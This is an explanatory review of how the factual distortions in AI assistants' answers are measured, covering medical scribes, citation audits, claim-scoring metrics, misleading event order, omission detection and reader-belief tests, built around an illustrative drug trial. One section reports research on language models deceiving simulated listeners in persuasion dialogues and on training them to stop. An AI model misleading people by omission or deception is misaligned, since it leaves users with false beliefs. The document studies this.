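Assistants that draft notes for doctors also seem to omit things more often than they invent them, though the difference is smaller. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review, describes a pilot study of 356 notes drafted by software that listens to consultations. The pilot found omissions in 18% of the notes and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3% of the notes, an error could have caused serious or imminent harm if uncorrected, but the review does not divide these errors by type.

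*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten doctors who used AI summaries of patients' records. When the doctors reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented content. One invention was an embedded error, in which the summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate".

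Doctors can report only the omissions they notice, so comments like these probably undercount them. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a doctor graded AI notes while listening to the original consultations, which makes missing details much easier to find.

Mistakes about the order of events also occur in practice. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* found events in the wrong sequence in 2 of 31 summaries. With so few summaries, the true rate could be from about 1% to 21%. The model also reported several times that a patient had received a drug when the doctor on the call had only considered it or had it ready.

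The raters in that study labelled some correct inferences as hallucinations because nobody had stated them on the call. Counts of "invented content" in medicine can therefore include true statements, which makes omissions look like a smaller share of errors than they are.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 visits and found that their errors had a low potential for harm on average. Even when the average is low, a few errors can still be dangerous, such as the one about the heart valve.

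### Citations

Links to sources should make all these faults easier to find if the linked pages support the text. *DeepTRACE* (2025) checked whether they did, statement by statement, for AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which search for longer and write reports. The systems included GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Gemini, Perplexity, Copilot and You.com. A language model rated the answers after the researchers had checked its agreement with human raters.

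Citation accuracy, or how often a cited source supports the statement it accompanies, ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. The tools also gave one-sided answers to questions people disagree about. The deep research versions sounded less overconfident, but one-sidedness remained just as much of a concern, since a report can be one-sided even if every sentence has a good source.

Another audit produced a much lower figure. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, Xu and colleagues found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims. This does not necessarily conflict with *DeepTRACE*, because Xu and colleagues counted claims, while *DeepTRACE* counted citations. If an assistant cites both the trial record and the sponsor's home page for Velorin's effect on symptoms, the claim has support but only half its citations are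 accurate.

An unsupported claim may still be true, since the assistant may have learned it in training and then attached a link that doesn't support it. Some links are also hard to audit. The survey describes a study in which 27.1% of the cited addresses yielded no usable text because the pages were inaccessible, deleted or not in text form.

Most readers would not notice the mismatch. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This figure is self-reported, but it is consistent with Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, in which most participants never opened a source. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, which took part in the EBU and BBC audit, called some references "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research without supporting the claim.

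### From distorted answers to false beliefs

A journalist who judges that an answer could materially mislead someone is making a prediction about readers. The news audit did not test this prediction, because nobody asked readers what they believed after seeing the answers.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpreted statements like "Velorin eases symptoms". Their interpretations differed, and the models gave such statements higher ratings than either group of people did. The paper suggests that models may overuse these statements because they read too much into them, and warns that scientists may unintentionally lead laypeople to overgeneralise. These findings make harm from broad summaries more plausible, but Peters and Chin-Yee's audit did not test what people believed after reading the summaries.

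Without such a measurement, we cannot determine from the rates in these audits how many people an assistant misleads. The 14% of news answers that seriously lacked context might mislead nearly everyone who reads them or only those who know nothing about the subject.

### Changes over time

If assistants invent less while their subtler faults persist, the remaining errors will be harder to spot. To test this, an audit has to measure both kinds of fault at two times. The BBC did something close to this, with its own December 2024 audit as the earlier measurement.

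| Significant issues in answers to the BBC's questions | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The subtler faults fell by more than the inaccuracies did, and the small drop in inaccuracies could be due to chance. If subtle faults were outlasting obvious ones, one would expect the opposite. However, the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, and the second set of questions probably included fewer breaking stories. The BBC's accuracy score also combines inventions with less obvious mistakes.

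The AI company Oumi audited Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for the *New York Times*. It ran 4,326 searches in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google had switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that correct answers rose from 85% to 91% of the total. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% of the total to 40%.

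AI programs did the scoring, and Oumi adjusted for their error rate, which it had measured by hand. Google says the study has "serious holes". According to Search Engine Land, the questions came from SimpleQA, a standard test of short factual questions. The results may therefore not apply to longer answers or typical searches.

A correct answer with a poor link doesn't mislead anyone, but it makes poor links less useful as a warning. If none of the wrong answers had full support, an answer not fully supported by its links would have a 32% chance of being wrong with Gemini 2, but only a 15% chance with Gemini 3. Readers who checked Gemini 3's links would therefore have less reason to act on what they found, even though about one in eleven of its answers was still wrong.

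## Scoring an answer claim by claim

The journalists in the EBU and BBC audit read every answer and looked up its facts by hand. That is too slow for developers who want to test thousands of answers each time they change a model, so they use programs that split an answer into claims, check each one and report the share that the evidence supports. Such a program can catch the wrong nausea figure in Version A of the Velorin summary. But the usual score doesn't reflect how serious an error is, and it misses false beliefs that readers form from true claims.

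### How the method works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the standard version of the method. They tested it on short biographies by language models, with Wikipedia as the reference. It has four steps:

1. A language model breaks the answer into "atomic facts", which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. A search program retrieves relevant passages from Wikipedia for each fact.
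3. A language model reads the passages and decides whether they support the fact.
4. The program divides the number of supported facts by the total number of facts.

A model's score is the average over all its answers, leaving out any in which it declined to answer.

Min and colleagues split answers into facts because whole sentences are too coarse to score. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and about 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. When people checked the facts, ChatGPT scored 58%, its predecessor InstructGPT scored 42%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%.

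The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every fact is equally important. The first two assumptions are reasonable for biographies and Wikipedia, but the third is doubtful for almost any text.

### Changes since 2023

In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE searches Google for evidence instead of Wikipedia. It also rewrites vague facts to make sense on their own ("he won the award" becomes a statement about a named person) and drops those it rates as irrelevant to the question.

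Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE still extracted too much, including opinions, trivia such as "3.2 is a number" and several overlapping versions of the same claim. Their program, VeriScore, extracts only claims that someone could check. It reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Three people compared lists of claims from the two programs and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments.

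SAFE and VeriScore also changed the score itself. Under the original formula, a model could do well by writing one safe sentence. The newer score, F1@K, combines the share of claims that are supported, P, with a measure of how much the answer contains, R:

R = min(number of supported claims / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full marks on R. The choice of K greatly affects the score. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, cites results in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 with K set to 64, but 66.4 with K set to 178. VeriScore sets K to the median for the type of question, which still penalises a short answer if other models write long ones.

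Researchers still use VeriScore, with stronger models as judges. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, kept VeriScore's three stages of extraction, retrieval and verification but ran them with GPT-5. Others have tried to make the process faster, as in *VeriFastScore* (2025), or to split answers into fewer pieces.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, argue that splitting can change a claim's meaning or remove context that the judge needs. Their program first maps how the people, things and dates in a sentence are connected. If the map is simple, the program checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks each connection, then runs a new search for any part that the first search could not settle. This method gave the best average results across the five judge models they tried. But ElementCheck judges one sentence at a time, so it would not detect that two true sentences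 are misleading in the order they appear.

### What claim scores do well

Scoring claims automatically is cheaper than having people check them. Min and colleagues paid about $4 for people to check one biography, so checking the 6,500 biographies they scored automatically would have cost about $26,000. VeriScore was not much cheaper at first, at $1,038 for 400 answers, or about $2.60 each, but Song and colleagues then trained small open models to do the same work.

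The method is also repeatable, because developers can run the same questions and the same judge on every new model. Models have improved greatly by this kind of measure. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports an error rate of about 1% for gpt-5-thinking on the FActScore questions. ChatGPT's 2023 score implies that 42% of its facts lacked support, but the model was not the only difference between the two tests, since gpt-5-thinking could browse the web.

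People agree fairly well on whether evidence supports a claim. Three annotators who checked the same 50 claims for VeriScore gave the same verdict on 82% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. Participants in Liang and colleagues' study agreed far less about paltering.

A list of verdicts shows where the errors are, which a single rating for the whole answer does not. Using such verdicts, Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were less often supported than those near the beginning. They also found that Perplexity's citations did not indicate accuracy, since 36.0% of its supported sentences had a citation, compared with 37.6% of its unsupported sentences.

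#### How reliable are the verdicts?

Recent models seem to be good at splitting answers into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 extracted claims against the original answers and found only one that misstated its source. Another 13 were accurate but made no sense out of context.

However, a list of accurate claims can leave out the connection between them. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A program can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory strengthened the reputation. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, none of the work it covered offers a criterion guaranteeing that splitting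 a claim preserves its truth.

Verdicts on individual facts are less certain than the overall scores suggest. Min and colleagues report that their best automatic scores were within two percentage points of human scores. But that figure compares averages, in which wrongly accepted facts can cancel out wrongly rejected ones. Random guessing would have given InstructGPT 50%, only 7.5 points from its true score. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their program is imperfect on individual facts, which matters when someone uses it to find a particular error.

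People who compared 320 claims with search results for VeriScore found that the results supported 55% and contradicted 2.8%. For the rest, the results were inconclusive, often because none of them mentioned part of the claim. VeriScore counts these claims as unsupported, so an answer can score lower for including true statements that are hard to look up.

### Scoring the Velorin summaries

The Velorin record shows whether each claim is true or false, so these problems do not arise. The table gives each version's share of supported claims and its F1@K for K = 12.

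| Version | Fault | Share supported | F1@12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Puts nausea at 2% instead of 12% | 11/12 = 0.92 | 0.92 |
| B | Reverses the order of two events | 12/12 = 1 | 1 |
| C | Leaves out the deaths | 11/11 = 1 | 0.96 |
| D | Says Velorin cured every patient | 11/12 = 0.92 | 0.92 |

A and D get the same score, even though D's error could persuade a patient to stop other treatment. B gets full marks on both measures. C loses a little on F1@12, but it would lose just as much for leaving out that Velorin is a tablet. It could also regain full marks by adding any true claim, such as the colour of the tablet. To penalise C specifically for what it left out, an evaluator would need a list of the results a summary must include.

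The scores also depend on how finely the program splits the text. If it split "Velorin is a tablet that patients take once a day" into three claims, Version A would have 13 true claims out of 14, and its score would rise from 0.92 to 0.93 even though the summary would be no more accurate.

#### Counting serious errors separately

Developers can deal with severity by counting major errors separately, as OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* does for four models.

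| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The figures for gpt-5-thinking imply about one incorrect claim for every three answers, but fewer than one answer in twenty contained a major error. Most of its errors must therefore have been minor, unless a few answers contained many major ones. The two measures can also rank models differently, since o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o on the share of incorrect claims but slightly worse on major errors.

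Even if all errors count equally, results for claims and for whole answers can differ widely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of the previous model, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. For example, if errors are independent, a model that makes 10 claims per answer, each with a 95% chance of being true, will have an error in about 40% of its answers. A model that makes 13 claims per answer, each with a 96% chance of being true, will have an error in about 41%.

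For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports whether an answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one that the user had flagged. The second measure concerns errors that mattered enough for someone to report, but it leaves out errors that users never noticed. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

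### True events in a false order

Version B gets a perfect score because the judge sees one claim at a time and cannot compare their order. Min and colleagues themselves warned that FActScore may not suit text that contains "intentional or implicit deception".

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this weakness directly. Their benchmark, MontageLie, takes its name from the film technique of giving real scenes a new meaning by rearranging them. They built it from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books, each with its source text, in the following way:

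1. The model gpt-4o-mini listed the events of a summary in chronological order.
2. A program shuffled the list to one of four degrees.
3. The model wrote a new summary from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time as if it came next in the story.
4. The model retold both the true and the false summaries with a different narrative technique, such as flashback.

The last step matters because a truthful summary can mention events out of order, as long as it makes clear when they happened. An evaluator therefore needs to do more than check that the sentences follow the order of the source.

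The researchers measured shuffling as the share of all pairs of events that were in the wrong order. When the share is lower, the text is closer to the truth and the falsehood is harder to find. Two annotators checked 200 of the false summaries and judged that nearly all kept the original events but changed the overall meaning.

The table gives each method's AUC for telling true summaries from false ones, where 50% is no better than guessing. AlignScore is an older method that checks whole sentences, and DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own attempt to fix the problem.

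| Difficulty | Pairs in the wrong order | FActScore | AlignScore | gpt-4o-mini reading the whole summary | DoveScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80–90% | 50.9% | 56.5% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| Medium | 55–65% | 51.1% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 68.3% |
| Hard | 30–40% | 50.2% | 56.8% | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| Extreme | 5–15% | 49.7% | 56.3% | 58.6% | 57.9% |
| Average | – | 50.5% | 56.6% | 64.2% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, even when more than 80% of the pairs were in the wrong order. The best existing evaluator was gpt-4o-mini, which read the source and the whole summary and rated how well they matched. FActScore also used gpt-4o-mini as its judge, so the difference of about 14 points between them comes from the method, not the model's ability.

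AlignScore's results are a little better than guessing but hardly change with the amount of shuffling, which suggests that its scores depended on something other than the order of events. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words and ignores their order, also reached 54% at every level. The true and false summaries must therefore also have differed slightly in wording, perhaps because a model wrote all the false ones while the true ones came from existing collections. This difference may also explain part of the other methods' success.

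#### Would current models do better?

The models in this test were small or are now old. Zheng and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, versions of Llama 3 with up to 70 billion parameters, and versions of Qwen-3 with up to 32 billion. The average for Qwen-3 rose with size, from 50.9% at 1.7 billion parameters to 63.5% at 32 billion. No one seems to have published a rerun with the leading models of late 2026, which would probably do much better when reading the whole summary.

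A better model would not fix this problem with FActScore. If every event in a summary is true, even a perfect judge would approve them all and give the true and false versions the same score. Formal logic would not solve the problem by itself either. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) points out that logic-based systems accept any claim that follows from true premises, even if it suggests something false. In one of its examples, a sentence about a couple's fight and break-up is misleading if the man had already decided to leave before the fight.

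Formal methods are much more useful for detecting errors in figures. *SoK* describes a program that compares financial claims with official company filings. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92 of them. A similar check against the trial record would catch the nausea figure in Version A but not the order of events in Version B.

Misleading order is also a problem outside text. *VisualMontage* (2026) studies how a sequence of authentic images can be used to manipulate the beliefs of AI agents that process images and language.

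### Adding a score for order

DoveScore keeps the steps of claim scoring but separates events, which have a place in time, from descriptive facts, which do not. After checking both kinds against the source, a model sorts the correct events twice, once in the order given by the source and once in the order given by the summary. The final score is

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D.

Here α is the share of the summary's facts that are events. S_E is the share of events that the source supports, and S_D is the same for descriptive facts. S_EO, the event order score, is 1 minus the share of pairs of correct events in the wrong order.

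DoveScore's average AUC of 65.3% is almost 15 points above FActScore's. But it is only one point above what the same model scores when asked to read the whole summary, and at the hardest level DoveScore did slightly worse. Its main advantage over a single overall rating is that it shows whether the facts or their order caused a low score. Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step most needs further work.

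The Velorin record has eight events and four descriptive facts, so α is 8/12. Eight events form 28 pairs, of which Version B gets one wrong. All its claims are true, so its score is

(8/12) × 1 × (27/28) + (4/12) × 1 ≈ 0.98.

Version A scores 0.92, as before, so DoveScore rates B higher, even though B hides the fact that the sponsor had seen interim data before it changed the main outcome. In B, 1 pair in 28 (3.6%) is shuffled. That is below the range of MontageLie's hardest level, where no method tested reached 60%.

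The penalty depends on how many pairs are swapped, not on how much the swaps mislead readers. A summary that said the computer assigned patients to groups before the clinics had finished enrolling them would also score 0.98, but few readers would think differently of the drug. The penalty for one swap also shrinks as an answer gets longer. With 20 events there are 190 pairs, so a single swap lowers S_EO by only 0.005.

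If an evaluator also listed B's implied claim about the order, ordinary claim scoring would give B 12 out of 13, or 0.92. This works only if someone thinks of the implication in advance.

### Giveaways in the test answers

Researchers often use collections of true and false answers to test how well a model can tell truth from falsehood. The results mean little if the false answers look different from the true ones. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, checked for such differences with a very simple program that predicted whether each answer was correct without access to the questions. It based its predictions on six features of the answer, including its length, its hedging and the number of negative words such as "not".

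On TruthfulQA, the source of Nahar and colleagues' questions, the program was right 68.9% of the time (AUC 71.5%). Negative words were the most useful clue, which makes sense because the correct reply to a question about a myth is often that something does not happen. The clue would help little in judging ordinary answers.

HaluEval QA, a collection of accurate and hallucinated answers, was far worse, with an AUC of 97.3%. Its hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3, so a program could do very well by marking long answers as false. HaluBench, another benchmark, has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 examples come from this collection. On MedHallu, a medical test, the AUC was 82.1%, and length explained only part of it. In some other collections, clues like length were almost no help in telling hallucinated answers from accurate ones.

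These results show that language models could rely on such clues, but do not prove that they do. They do not directly affect Nahar and colleagues' results, because models wrote new answers for those experiments.

Namjoo and colleagues reduced the problem in TruthfulQA by removing the pairs of answers that most strengthened the pattern. On the remaining 476 of 790 pairs, the AUC was 52.8%, close to guessing. This cleaning protects only against these six clues, and a more capable program might find others.

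Researchers who write their own test can avoid most of these clues by changing as little as possible between the true and false versions of a claim. "Nausea affected 2% of the patients on Velorin" and "Nausea affected 12% of the patients on Velorin" have the same length and tone, so a checker has to consult the record to tell which is true.

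## Scoring omissions and the reader's final belief

Even a perfect check against the trial record would pass Version C of the Velorin summary, which leaves out the deaths but states nothing false. To catch the omission, an evaluator has to judge the summary as a whole. They can look for missing facts that would change how a reader understands it or measure what readers believe afterwards.

### Looking for hidden evidence

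In *Beware of deception*, Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023) tried to detect statements that deliberately leave out important details. One of their examples is "Electronic gadgets mandatory for ecensus in 2023", which doesn't mention that the government would provide the gadgets. Computer scientists often call such statements half-truths even if every word is true, but they are narrative distortion by omission.

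Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, built a program called TRACER to find these omissions in political claims. It works in four steps:

1. A model sorts the evidence about a claim into facts that the claim presents and facts that it leaves out.
2. A second model writes down the conclusion that the claim invites.
3. A model lists the assumptions behind that conclusion and asks of each one whether the conclusion would be less likely if the assumption were false.
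4. If the hidden evidence bears on an assumption that matters, the program reconsiders the verdict and may change "true" to "half-true".

For example, an existing fact-checking program accepted the claim that utility bills were higher "under the Obama economy". Bills had risen, but TRACER found evidence that electricity prices rose faster under the previous president. This weakens the suggestion that Obama's policies were to blame, so TRACER changed the verdict to half-true.

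The researchers tested TRACER on 2,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. They added it to two existing methods. HiSS splits a claim into parts, and the other, simpler method asks a model to reason step by step.

| Method | Half-true claims found | "Half-true" verdicts that were right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 37.9% | 53.7% | 78.3% |
| HiSS with TRACER | 66.8% | 55.3% | 81.9% |
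| Step-by-step reasoning | 63.8% | 45.0% | 76.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with TRACER | 79.3% | 48.5% | 78.5% |

TRACER found many more of the half-true claims than before, and its verdicts were slightly more reliable, but about half of its "half-true" verdicts were still wrong. The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because 1,501 of the 2,000 claims were false, so a program that labelled every claim false would have scored 75%. Only 93 claims were true and complete, so the test gives little evidence of how often TRACER would wrongly flag a good answer from an assistant.

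Step 3 helps limit false alarms. When Tang and colleagues switched off the part that tests each assumption, the program wrongly flagged more claims, and its average F1 score across the three verdicts fell from 65.7 to 61.7.

TRACER also had the advantage of evidence from PolitiFact's own articles, with the verdicts removed, so a journalist had already found the missing facts. The trial record would serve the same purpose for Velorin, but for many questions nobody has assembled one. The program is also built on the assumption that each claim leads readers to one clear conclusion, whereas a long answer may lead them to several. In a follow-up, *Debating the Unspoken*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have AI agents with different roles debate what a claim leaves out.

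### Comparing a preview with the full article

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, studied the headline and photo shown when someone shares a news story on social media. A model first wrote what a reader would infer from this preview alone, then what a reader would understand from the full article. The preview counted as misleading if the article overturned the reader's idea of what had happened, who was responsible or how serious it was, but not if the article only added detail.

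In one case, the headline said that members of the Turkish military were standing guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square. A reader might think the soldiers were keeping order, but the article described a failed coup by part of the military.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the previews separately, and the researchers kept only those that both models labelled the same way. They then tested other models on 1,000 previews, half of them misleading. The table adds each model's d′ and the share of its flags that would be right if only one preview in 50 were misleading, both calculated from the published results.

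| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Flags that would be right at 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% | 1.4 | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 71% | 32% | 1.0 | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% | 2.5 | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 76% | 19% | 1.6 | 8% |
| OMGuard (Qwen3-VL-8B with extra training) | 88% | 16% | 2.2 | 10% |

The ordinary small model missed most of the misleading previews. Its reasoning version caught more, but only because it labeled previews misleading more readily overall. Its d′ was lower, meaning it was worse at telling misleading previews from harmless ones. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models often treated harmless differences between preview and article as misleading.

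OMGuard, the researchers' own system, and the ordinary 235B model were both right 86% of the time on this balanced test. If errors were rare, however, only one in ten of OMGuard's flags would be right, compared with more than one in four of the 235B model's.

Real previews are probably harder to judge than these. The two labelling models disagreed on up to 16% of the original cases, and removing those cases took out many borderline ones. Three people later agreed with 94% of the labels, but seeing the model's interpretations and verdict first may have swayed them. Some still disagreed about the Turkish headline, because they had assumed from the start that the soldiers were part of a major military action.

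### Which omissions matter

One objection to all these methods is that every summary omits something, as do accurate news stories. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used a program to classify what was missing from real news and from misinformation. Misinformation more often left out comparisons and the views of people affected, while real news more often left out complexity. The program may have misclassified some cases, but the result suggests that the kind of omission is more informative than the number of omissions.

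In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of AI agents different facts about 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories, then tracked which facts the agents still mentioned after each of three rounds of discussion. GPT-5 judged whether the set of facts that at least one agent still mentioned would give a reader a significantly wrong understanding of the issue. The share of sets judged misleading rose from 31% after the first round to 65% after the third for the dilemmas, and from 34% to 58% for the news stories.

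Sets with fewer surviving facts were more likely to be misleading, but the correlations were only −0.26 and −0.31. The share of surviving facts therefore accounted for less than 10% of the variation in GPT-5's verdicts. Losing a caveat or counterevidence can mislead more than losing several background details.

These misleading rates depend heavily on GPT-5, which extracted the facts, decided which ones survived, and judged whether each set was misleading. The researchers had people check other parts of the method, but not the verdicts on whether a set was misleading. GPT-5 may also have labeled uninformative sets as misleading. When given only the facts that all agents still mentioned, it labeled about 90% or more of the sets misleading, even after the first round. Some of those sets may have contained too little information for a reader to form any view.

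The three studies propose similar tests for whether a missing fact matters.

| Study | A missing fact matters if |
|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues (TRACER) | Revealing it would make the implied conclusion much less plausible |
| Li and colleagues | It overturns the reader's main judgment, rather than adding detail |
| Wan and colleagues | Leaving it out could change how people interpret the issue, which trade-offs they consider or what they decide |

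Version C would fail all three tests for leaving out the deaths, at least if readers take the summary to imply that Velorin prolongs life. Leaving out that Velorin is a tablet would pass all three. Leaving out the nausea would probably pass the first two, because a reader who learns that 12% of patients had nausea will still believe that Velorin eases symptoms. It would fail the third, because nausea is one of the drawbacks a patient has to weigh.

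The third test is also hard to apply consistently. People agreed with Wan and colleagues' labels for important facts only 77% of the time, and they agreed with each other only moderately (0.54, where 1 is perfect). Naming the decision the summary should support would probably help, because a patient choosing a treatment and a student writing about trial design need different facts.

A few extra words can sometimes correct a harmful omission, so brevity is not always a good excuse for one. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5 to correct the 500 misleading previews in their test by rewriting the headline, with at most three extra words. According to their own labelling method, GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time when it could rewrite freely and 54% when it had to stay close to the original. Adding "deaths did not differ" to Version C would correct the most serious false impression.

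### Measuring the takeaway belief

A more direct approach is to ask readers, as in the experiment suggested earlier for Version B. Suppose that researchers randomly give some people Version C and others the full Velorin record, then ask both groups how likely it is that the drug prevents deaths. Readers of C say 70% on average, and readers of the record say 20%. The distortion is

average belief after the answer − average belief after the full evidence = 70 − 20 = 50 percentage points.

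#### Prior beliefs

Some readers would have expected a heart failure drug to save lives before they read anything. Suppose a third group reads nothing and puts the chance at 65%. Version C then raised belief by only 5 points, and the other 45 points arise because it didn't correct what people already thought. C did little harm compared with no answer but a lot compared with a complete one. The second comparison is fairer when a user has asked for a summary of the trial.

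Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, use the first kind of comparison. They had pairs of AI models hold conversations in which one tried, for example, to interest the other in a house or a charity. A language model estimated what the listener believed about a short list of facts before the conversation and after each message. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

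(distance from the truth at the end − distance from the truth at the start) / number of messages from the speaker,

where the distance is the sum, over all the facts, of the gap between the listener's belief and the truth. A positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth. If 20% is the right answer about Velorin and deaths, Version C scores (50 − 45)/1, or 5 points.

Subtracting the starting belief has a clear advantage over an earlier measure, deceptive regret, which counts any change of mind. In one conversation, an honest seller corrected a buyer's mistakes about a house. The seller scored a high 2 on deceptive regret because the buyer's beliefs had changed so much. The seller's belief misalignment score was −0.67, which correctly showed that the buyer had moved closer to the truth.

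The disadvantage is that an omission scores zero if it leaves an existing false belief in place. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a charity worker who avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. A count of deceptive statements gives this conversation 0, while belief misalignment gives it 0.25, which they present as evidence that their measure catches omissions. But according to the beliefs they report, the simulated donor already thought that the charity had helped 100 children before the conversation. The score rose only because the donor changed their mind about two other facts. One was the charity's plan for a community kitchen, which the donor stopped believing in even though the worker had described it repeatedly.

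#### How well does the measure work?

Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Belief misalignment had the highest correlation with their ratings.

| Measure | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.79 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.74 |
| Share of messages judged deceptive | 0.67 |
| Share of messages judged false | 0.61 |
| Average rating of deceptiveness by a model | 0.58 |

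With only 60 conversations, the 95% interval for the top figure runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so its lead over deceptive regret could easily be due to chance. The raters judged how deceptive the speaker was but did not report what they would have believed in the listener's place, so the experiment does not show that the simulated beliefs match real ones.

The average scores are easy to misread as rates of deception. For the house conversations, the original scores generally ran from −1 to 0.5, and the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. If they used the usual linear rescaling, the average of 0.42 corresponds to an original score of about −0.37, which would mean that the average conversation moved the buyer closer to the truth.

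Abdulhai and colleagues also used the measure as a training penalty. The resulting model scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard version. Its success at the task fell from 0.53 to 0.40, although results varied widely between conversations. This is promising, but the training relied on a simulated listener. As with training on human approval, the model may still mislead people in ways that the measure did not detect.

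#### Simulated readers

Simulated readers are inexpensive, and researchers can reset them and show them another version of the same text, but they are a doubtful substitute for people. *Generics in science communication* found that language models interpret broad scientific statements differently from both scientists and laypeople. A model whose training data included the Velorin trial could also fill in the missing deaths correctly where a patient would fill them in wrongly.

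Abdulhai and colleagues note that their measure also depends on the listener. It understates deception if the listener is stubborn and overstates it if the listener reads too much into small cues. They assumed a trusting listener and treated the facts as unrelated, which leaves out inferences from one fact to another. In their example, a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer wrongly concludes that it has many bedrooms. Version C misleads in the same way, since readers infer longer life from milder symptoms.

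A reasonable compromise is to use simulated readers to flag suspicious answers, then test those answers on people. Researchers should also test a random sample of the unflagged answers, or they won't find out what the simulation misses.

#### When the truth is in dispute

The full record does not always settle what people should believe. In the Velorin trial, 21 of the 300 patients in each group died. The 95% interval for the drug's effect runs from about a 44% reduction in the risk of death to a 79% increase. A reader could therefore reasonably still see a 20% chance that Velorin prevents deaths, but a scoring method that treated "prevents deaths" as false would penalise them.

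One solution is to ask experts for a reasonable range before anyone sees the answers. If they consider anything from 10% to 30% reasonable, a reader's belief of 70% is at least 40 points too high. Another is to ask readers about the evidence itself, for example whether fewer patients died on Velorin than on the placebo in this trial, because researchers can check their answers exactly against the trial record. On moral and political questions, experts may not agree on any useful range, so researchers should limit the test to the factual beliefs behind people's opinions.

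### A combined evaluation

Researchers could combine these methods with the earlier findings on rare errors and human attention. The following design draws on separate studies. It is not an established benchmark, and its numbers are invented.

1. Experts choose records such as the Velorin trial. For each one, they list the facts a summary must include, write the takeaway questions and agree on reasonable answers. They also give each possible false belief a severity weight, based on the harm it could do.
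2. Researchers write a clean summary of each record and several distorted versions that differ from it as little as possible. To match the length of the clean summary, the version without the deaths gains a harmless true claim, such as the colour of the tablet.
3. One group of readers looks for errors. Each reader gets 20 summaries, only one of which is distorted, or whatever share an audit of the assistant suggests.
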